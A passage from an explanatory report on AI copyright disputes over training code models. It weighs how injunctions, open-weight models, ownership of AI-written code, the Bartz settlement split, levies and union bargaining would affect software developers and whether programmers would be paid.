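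Such an order is unlikely if only a small part of the training data infringed. The Department of Justice argues in a footnote to its statement that a remedy should go no further than the plaintiffs need, and that a "tiny sliver" of outputs that reproduce protected work could not justify an order against training or against a model's output in general. This is a good argument about outputs, but it is weaker if a court has found that the training itself infringed. Even then, a judge could tell the developer to leave the plaintiffs' code out of its next model, which would hardly weaken the model.

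### How long would an order hold agents back?

Losing the newest model might reduce developers' output less than it seems. He and colleagues looked for an extra gain in output among AI users after each of three major model releases between September 2025 and February 2026, and found none that was statistically significant. Output did rise with how much developers had used AI. The evidence is weak because few developers worked without AI by then, and because the comparison would miss any gain that reached everyone at once.

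The developer could retrain without the disputed code. Nobody has shown that a large model trained only on permitted code can match the best ones, but the developer would need to leave out only the code the court had ruled it could not use. In the meantime, it could keep customers on an older model, if the order did not cover that model.

#### Open-weight models

An order against one company does not remove copies of a model that other companies have already downloaded. Amazon released an open-weight model, Ergo, on 1 December 2026. It passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's own coding test, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85%, but Ergo cost a tenth as much, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights*.

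To estimate the cost of a forced switch, suppose those pass rates held for the eight-hour task. Each attempt needs an hour of review, and if it fails, an engineer does the task from scratch. If Opus 5.5 costs $19 per attempt, the average task costs about $220 with Opus and $350 with Ergo, both less than half the cost of the engineer alone. The switch would create some work for engineers, raising their time per task from about 2.2 hours to 3.8, but that is still less than half of the original eight hours.

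The Rundown AI reports that China's open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro did better than Ergo on two coding tests. Some American companies would avoid a Chinese model because of security concerns. A copyright owner would have difficulty stopping those that used one, because the owner would have to show that the weights contain a copy of the code and then sue each user separately.

Open-weight models do not replace everything that vendors sell. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), an analysis for investors, says that benchmark leads halve in 6 to 12 months, but that customers have built Claude Code so deeply into their systems for testing and releasing software that changing models would not dislodge it. If that is right, a company that had to give up a model would face some disruption, but the vendor could keep the surrounding tools and put a different model into them.

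#### Training abroad

An AI company could also train its next model in a country with looser rules, such as Japan. If the finished weights did not contain copies of the code, the code's owner would have little to sue over in the United States. The European Union's AI Act tries to stop companies from avoiding its copyright rules this way when they sell models in the EU, as The Next Web explains, but US copyright law has no similar rule for AI models.

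The Department of Justice argues against requiring licences at all because developers in countries that often ignore American copyright would gain an advantage. Whether or not that is a good reason to change the law, it suggests that a strict American ruling would not keep capable agents from employers for long. An order that removed the best models might set companies back by several months, or perhaps a year or two, if open-weight developers kept catching up at the pace PitchBook describes.

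### Effects that the cost calculation leaves out

#### Fewer vendors

If licence fees shut out smaller developers, as the Justice Department fears, the remaining vendors could charge more. The *New York Times* rejects the Department's argument. Its spokesperson said the government was siding with "a handful of trillion-dollar AI companies" that simply need to pay fairly.

The effect on competition depends largely on how the developers pay. A flat fee of $100 million would be about 0.15% of Anthropic's yearly revenue at its current rate, but twice the yearly revenue of a start-up that earns $50 million. A royalty set as a percentage of revenue would not put the start-up at the same disadvantage. If competition weakened and prices doubled, the eight-hour task with a one-hour review would cost $130 instead of $111. Customers would pay more, but little work would return to engineers.

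#### Cautious buyers

Legal uncertainty can cost a company more than a royalty. Suppose one agent task in 10,000 leads to a copyright claim that costs $500,000. That adds $50 to the expected cost of every task, more than ten times the $4.75 that the royalty adds. A vendor's indemnity can remove much of this risk, but smaller customers often don't have one.

The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Anthropic's Landmark Copyright Settlement* (2025), described the law as unsettled even after Anthropic agreed to pay. Anthropic's prospectus similarly warns investors that courts have not authoritatively resolved how copyright law and open-source licences apply to training, according to *Anthropic's IPO S1 defends fair use in acquiring & using training data* (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026).

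A ruling against AI companies could make some buyers wait, particularly banks and government contractors. But a settled royalty might encourage buyers if the licence also covered the model's output, because they would know what they owed. Legal uncertainty has not stopped most companies from adopting AI so far. In a survey cited by He et al., more than 70% of developers said they used AI every day in 2026.

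#### Programmers who stop publishing

A win for AI companies might eventually weaken their models by leaving them less public code to train on. People publish code to get credit, attract users or show employers what they can do. If courts decided that anyone may train on it without permission, some programmers might keep their code private. Companies that give away a program and sell a commercial version would have another reason to do so, since one person with a coding agent can now rewrite a public library, as happened with chardet.

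AI companies already hold copies of older code, so models would mainly lose access to new libraries and new versions of programming languages. Agents would make more mistakes with those, and their code would take longer to review. This would happen slowly, and engineers would suffer too, because they use the same libraries and learn from the same code.

Any estimate of how many programmers would stop publishing their code is a guess. GitHub's terms have let GitHub and Microsoft train on public code since April 2026, so programmers who strongly object already have a reason to leave. Most open-source projects also need to be public to attract contributors, whatever the courts decide.

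### Who owns code that an AI wrote?

Companies that replace engineers with agents may also lose the copyright in their own software. Under US law, only a human can be an author. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Copyright Office's refusal to register a picture because the applicant had named an AI system as its only author. The Office concluded the same year that a prompt alone does not normally give the user enough control over the result to count as its author. A person can still hold copyright in the parts they write, their creative changes to the AI's output, and the way they select and arrange it.

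If an engineer asks an agent for a billing program and ships whatever it writes, the company may have no copyright in the program. In that case, a competitor who obtained the code could copy it without infringing. If an employee had written the same program, the company would own the copyright and could sue.

This gives companies a reason to keep engineers, but the reason is weaker for those that run their software on their own servers, because they can keep the code as a trade secret. The company in He and colleagues' study sells an online service to businesses, so its customers never receive the code and it has less need for copyright. By April 2026, it was labelling about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored.

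The risk is greater for a company that sells source code or publishes it under a copyleft licence. Copyleft works only because copying the code without permission would infringe copyright. If nobody owns the copyright, people can copy the code and ignore the licence's conditions. The MIT licence on the rewritten chardet may have the same problem, depending on how much of the new code's expression came from Blanchard rather than Claude.

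A company can deal with this by paying an engineer to write the most distinctive parts or to rework what the agent produces. The engineer has to contribute some of the expression, so reviewing and approving the code is not enough. An extra hour of this work would raise the cost of the eight-hour task to $203, still far below $736. The company would own only the engineer's contribution, and if it registered the program, it would have to tell the Copyright Office about any substantial parts the AI wrote.

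## Would programmers themselves be paid?

If a court made AI companies pay for the code they trained on, the money would go to the copyright owners. Most professional programmers do not own the code they write at work. Many who own some code would have trouble proving it, and their shares would be small.

### Who owns the code?

#### Employees

Under US law, anything an employee creates as part of their regular duties is a "work made for hire". The employer is both its legal author and its owner, as the U.S. Copyright Office's *Works Made for Hire* explains. An older circular from the office gives a staff programmer's software as an example. The employee never had a copyright to sell, and lacks the right that other authors sometimes have to take back a copyright they transferred.

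Suppose a bank publishes some of its code, an AI company trains on it, and a court awards damages. The bank would get the money, even if it had already used the model to replace the programmers who wrote the code.

#### Freelancers

A freelancer who signs nothing keeps the copyright. Commissioned work is made for hire only if it falls into one of nine categories and both sides have agreed in a signed document that it is made for hire. The categories include translations, atlases and tests, but not software.

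*Aymes v. Bonelli* (1992) shows how courts decide whether a programmer was an employee. Clifford Aymes wrote a program that tracked stock and sales for a chain of swimming pool shops. When he left in 1982, the company owed him $14,560, and its president refused to pay unless Aymes gave up his rights in the program. The trial judge counted the factors on each side and decided that Aymes was an employee. The Second Circuit reversed that decision because some factors matter much more than others. The company had given Aymes no health insurance and paid none of his payroll taxes, so it could not call him an employee ten years later to defeat his copyright claim.

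Many clients avoid this problem with a contract that assigns them the copyright, which leaves the freelancer with no more claim than an employee. A freelancer who has not signed one could claim, but code written for a client is often private and so less likely to be in a training set. Most freelancers would therefore have a better claim over tools they have published themselves.

#### Side projects

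Programmers who work on their own projects in the evenings may not own those either. Jeffrey Peiffer and his employer, Avtec, fought over who owned a program he had written. In *Avtec Systems v. Peiffer* (1994), the Fourth Circuit traced the dispute to their failure to put ownership in writing. It sent part of the case back, and the trial court decided that Peiffer was the owner. Avtec appealed again and lost (Fourth Circuit, 1995).

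Peiffer's win offers professional programmers limited encouragement. The court also observed in its 1994 opinion that when a program is the kind of work an employee is paid to do, courts tend not to let the employee keep the copyright just because they wrote it at home. For a professional programmer, that could describe almost any program.

Employment contracts often claim side projects too. California's Labor Code section 2870 bars employers from using such clauses to claim an invention that an employee developed entirely on their own time, without the employer's equipment or trade secrets, unless it relates to the employer's business or results from work for the employer. This protects an engineer at a small payroll company who writes a chess program, but it does much less for one at a company that sells phones, maps, advertising and cloud computing, because nearly any program relates to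 some part of that business.

#### Projects with many contributors

Volunteers who contribute to an open-source project usually keep the copyright in their code and license it to everyone. Some projects ask contributors to assign their copyright to a foundation or company, which can then sue on behalf of the whole project. Without such assignments, a project with 400 contributors may have hundreds of copyright owners, and some of them will be the contributors' employers. Someone who fixed one line probably owns nothing, because the change is too small to count as original.

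If the contributors count as joint authors, any of them can grant a non-exclusive licence without asking the others, but must share the fee with them. An AI company could then settle with one contributor and use that licence as a defence against the other 399. Courts accept joint authorship only if the contributors intended it, which is doubtful when they have never met.

| Group | Who usually owns the code? | Could they claim? |
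|---|---|---|
| Employee | The employer | No, except for a side project that the employer cannot claim |
| Freelancer who assigned the copyright | The client | No |
| Freelancer who signed nothing | The freelancer | Yes, if the code was in the training set |
| Open-source maintainer | The maintainer, for their own part | Yes, but few have registered, and a permissive licence may already allow the training |
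| Software company | The company | Yes, with the best chance of a large award if it registers and sells its code |

The people who have lost most from AI so far are mainly young people whom companies did not hire. They own the least code, because someone who never got a first job has no professional code to claim payment for.

### How authors and publishers divided the *Bartz* money

Book authors have already faced this question in the $1.5 billion *Bartz* settlement over pirated books. Lawyers' fees and other costs came out of the fund first. The lawyers had asked for $187.5 million, and the judge reduced this to about $101.6 million. The rest is shared among the works that owners claimed by the deadline, which were 440,490 of the 482,460 covered. That comes to about $3,127 per claimed work, according to a calculation by the novelist Courtney Milan that Writer Beware reproduces.

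The Authors Guild's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* sets out how that sum is divided:

- If a publisher still holds the rights to a trade or university press book, the author and publisher get half each, unless their contract provides otherwise.
- Co-authors share the author's half.
- An author who is the sole owner, for example because the book is self-published, gets everything.
- Textbooks have no standard split, so the contract decides.

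If the parties cannot agree, a court-appointed official called a special master decides, and nobody can appeal. The Guild expected the first payments, $2,203.56 for each undisputed work, to go out in the week of 23 November 2026.

Each author's share shrinks as the number of co-authors grows. Authors Alliance's *Bartz v Anthropic Settlement Gets Preliminary Approval* (2025) repeats an example from the official plan, in which a university press takes $1,500 of a $3,000 payment and three co-authors get $500 each. Publishers also collect on many titles. Bloomsbury has 14,087 on the list, so its half would be about $21 million. Many authors were angry about this because the publishers had not written the books. The publishers answer that they own publishing rights that Anthropic infringed.

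The closest parallel to employed programmers is authors who wrote a chapter, assigned all the rights and receive no royalties. Authors Alliance's *The Anthropic Settlement* (2025) points out that such authors may not belong to the settlement class, in which case the publisher would presumably take the whole payment. Some other authors missed out because their publishers had never registered their books, though Macmillan offered to compensate its authors for the loss.

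### What the same scheme would meet in code

The *Bartz* administrator started with a list of books that each had a registration number. With help from authors' groups and more than 170 publishers, it sent notices to 594,945 people who might own rights in the books, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California. An administrator for code would lack most of this information and help.

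Forks would complicate claims from the start. A popular library may exist in thousands of copies on GitHub, and each account holder could file a claim, some in good faith. The copy left in the training set after deduplication may not be the original author's, so the administrator would have to find out who wrote the library.

Dividing the money within a project would be just as awkward. Git, which most projects use to track changes, can show who last edited each line. But a person who ran an automatic formatter over the whole project would appear to have written most of it, and someone who spent a month finding a fault and fixed it in two lines would get almost nothing. Payment per line would also reward needlessly long code.

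Anonymous accounts add a problem that publishers seldom have. Even if the administrator can reach the person behind an account, that person has to show that it is theirs and that they did not write the code for an employer.

#### A $1 billion fund

Suppose that AI companies pay $1 billion into a fund and an administrator divides it equally among 10 million contributors:

$1,000,000,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = $100 each

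A payment of $100 per contributor, before costs, is what a US software developer on median pay earns in about an hour and a half. If finding and paying each contributor cost $31, as the *Bartz* administrator expected to spend per book, $69 would be left. Lawyers' fees at the *Bartz* rate of 6.8% would reduce that to about $62.

Other ways of dividing the fund would pay some people much more, though not enough to replace a salary. If half the fund went to the 100,000 most active contributors, they would get $5,000 each before costs, and everyone else about $50. If only one contributor in ten filed a claim and the administrator split the fund among them, each would get $1,000. The Authors Guild puts the typical claim rate in class actions at about 10%, although authors claimed 91% of the *Bartz* works.

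### Do programmers want payment?

The evidence is thin, but programmers seem at least as concerned about permission and credit as about money. In *What Makes Code Generation Ethically Sourced?*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) asked an open question of 32 people who use, build or study code models. Fifteen brought up licensing or copyright, six mentioned consent, and three said that people who wrote training code should be paid. Six of the 32 had previously asked for their repositories to be left out of The Stack, and three of these wanted developers to train only on code whose owners had opted in. One wanted this rule to cover MIT-licensed code published before language models became common.

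The sample was small, and only five of the 32 respondents were software developers by occupation. An open-ended question also undercounts people who would have supported payment if asked about it directly. Most respondents would not give up more than 10% of a model's accuracy for ethical sourcing.

*The BigCode Project Governance Card* (2023) reports that the makers of The Stack consulted people whose data it contained. Most were neutral to positive about training on their permissively licensed code, but some objected that using it without payment was unfair. The consultation took place partly at events about open data, which probably attract people who like to share.

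*Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) found that 64% of 76 AI practitioners opposed training on copyrighted material without consent, compared with 90% of 212 members of the public. The question covered all kinds of work and did not mention payment.

### Other ways to pay

Copyright can also offer no remedy for the harm. Tailwind Labs makes a free toolkit for designing web pages, published under the MIT licence, and sells extras to people who visit its documentation. In January 2026 its founder, Adam Wathan, said the company had laid off three of its four engineers because programmers were asking AI instead of visiting the documentation. Google and others then offered sponsorship. A copyright suit would have been little use, since the licence allows copying and the company's loss came from the fall in visitors.

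#### Collective licensing

A collecting society sells one blanket licence for all its members' work and divides the fees among them, as GEMA does for German songwriters. In September 2025 STIM, its Swedish counterpart, launched a licence for AI companies to train on music. Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models*, note that a blanket licence may be enough where creators mainly want money, because nobody has to trace which work influenced which output. Such a licence does little for a programmer who publishes code to build a reputation.

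Programmers have no such society, and AI companies would have no reason to pay one for code they are already allowed to copy. The Justice Department's objection to licensing, that most of the fees would go to established media companies, also applies to software, where a large share would go to companies such as Microsoft, which sells Copilot.

#### A levy on AI revenue

Many European countries add a small charge to devices that can copy music and films, and pass the money to artists. A government could similarly tax AI companies without deciding whether training infringes copyright. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested in May 2025 that about 3% of AI revenue could go to the government to redistribute. At its third-quarter 2026 revenue rate, Anthropic alone would pay about $2 billion a year.

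Supporters like that the money would grow with the use of AI and could go to people who own no copyright. Critics can object that the tax would fall as heavily on a model that helps a doctor as on one that replaces a programmer, and that customers would pay some of it. The government would also have to decide who gets the money. If the $2 billion were split equally among 10 million contributors, each would get $200 a year.

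#### Payment by measured contribution

Some researchers want to pay people according to how much their work improved the model. One proposal uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint gain. Suppose a model passes 40% of a set of tests when trained without either of two date-handling libraries, 60% when trained with only one of them, and 64% when trained with both. Whichever library the developer adds first contributes 20 points, and the other contributes 4. The Shapley value averages over both orders, so each library is credited with 12 of the 24 points gained.

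Calculating each library's exact contribution to a model would require training a separate model on every possible combination of libraries. Two libraries need four models, and 30 need more than a billion. Researchers therefore estimate the contributions, but Wührl and colleagues describe attribution as largely unsolved, and it also requires AI companies to disclose their training data. Even with perfect measurement, common code would earn each author very little, because many people have written something similar.

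#### Union bargaining

Unions can negotiate over AI regardless of who owns the code. Wührl and colleagues also cite a proposal for data creators to bargain in coalitions. But GitHub's terms already give Microsoft the right to train on users' public code, so programmers there have little left to withhold.

Employees have more leverage over their own employer. About 300 game testers at ZeniMax, which Microsoft owns, won terms in December 2023 that require the company to notify their union if its use of AI may affect their work, and to bargain over the effects on request. Their first full contract, ratified in June 2025, also covers how games credit testers. A union of engineers could ask for similar terms, or for a share of the fees if their employer licensed its code for training.

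However, few American programmers belong to a union, and a union contract covers only people who work for the employer that signed it. It may also protect existing staff at the expense of young people looking for a first job.

#### Help for displaced workers

A government can also help people who lose work to AI, whether or not they wrote code. The United States did something similar for workers who lost jobs to foreign trade, offering retraining and extended benefits under Trade Adjustment Assistance until the programme stopped accepting new groups of workers in 2022. Helping fewer people allows much larger payments. The $1 billion that gives each of 10 million contributors $100 would pay about 7,500 software developers the median wage for a year.

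But officials would have to decide who had lost a job to AI. Since March 2025 New York has asked employers that report mass layoffs whether automation was a cause, but an employer that wants to avoid bad publicity has a reason to answer no. Help that depends on a layoff would also miss graduates who were never hired. Most of them cannot claim unemployment benefits either, because those depend on past earnings. A subsidy for employers that take on junior programmers would reach them, although some of the money would go to companies that would have hired them anyway.
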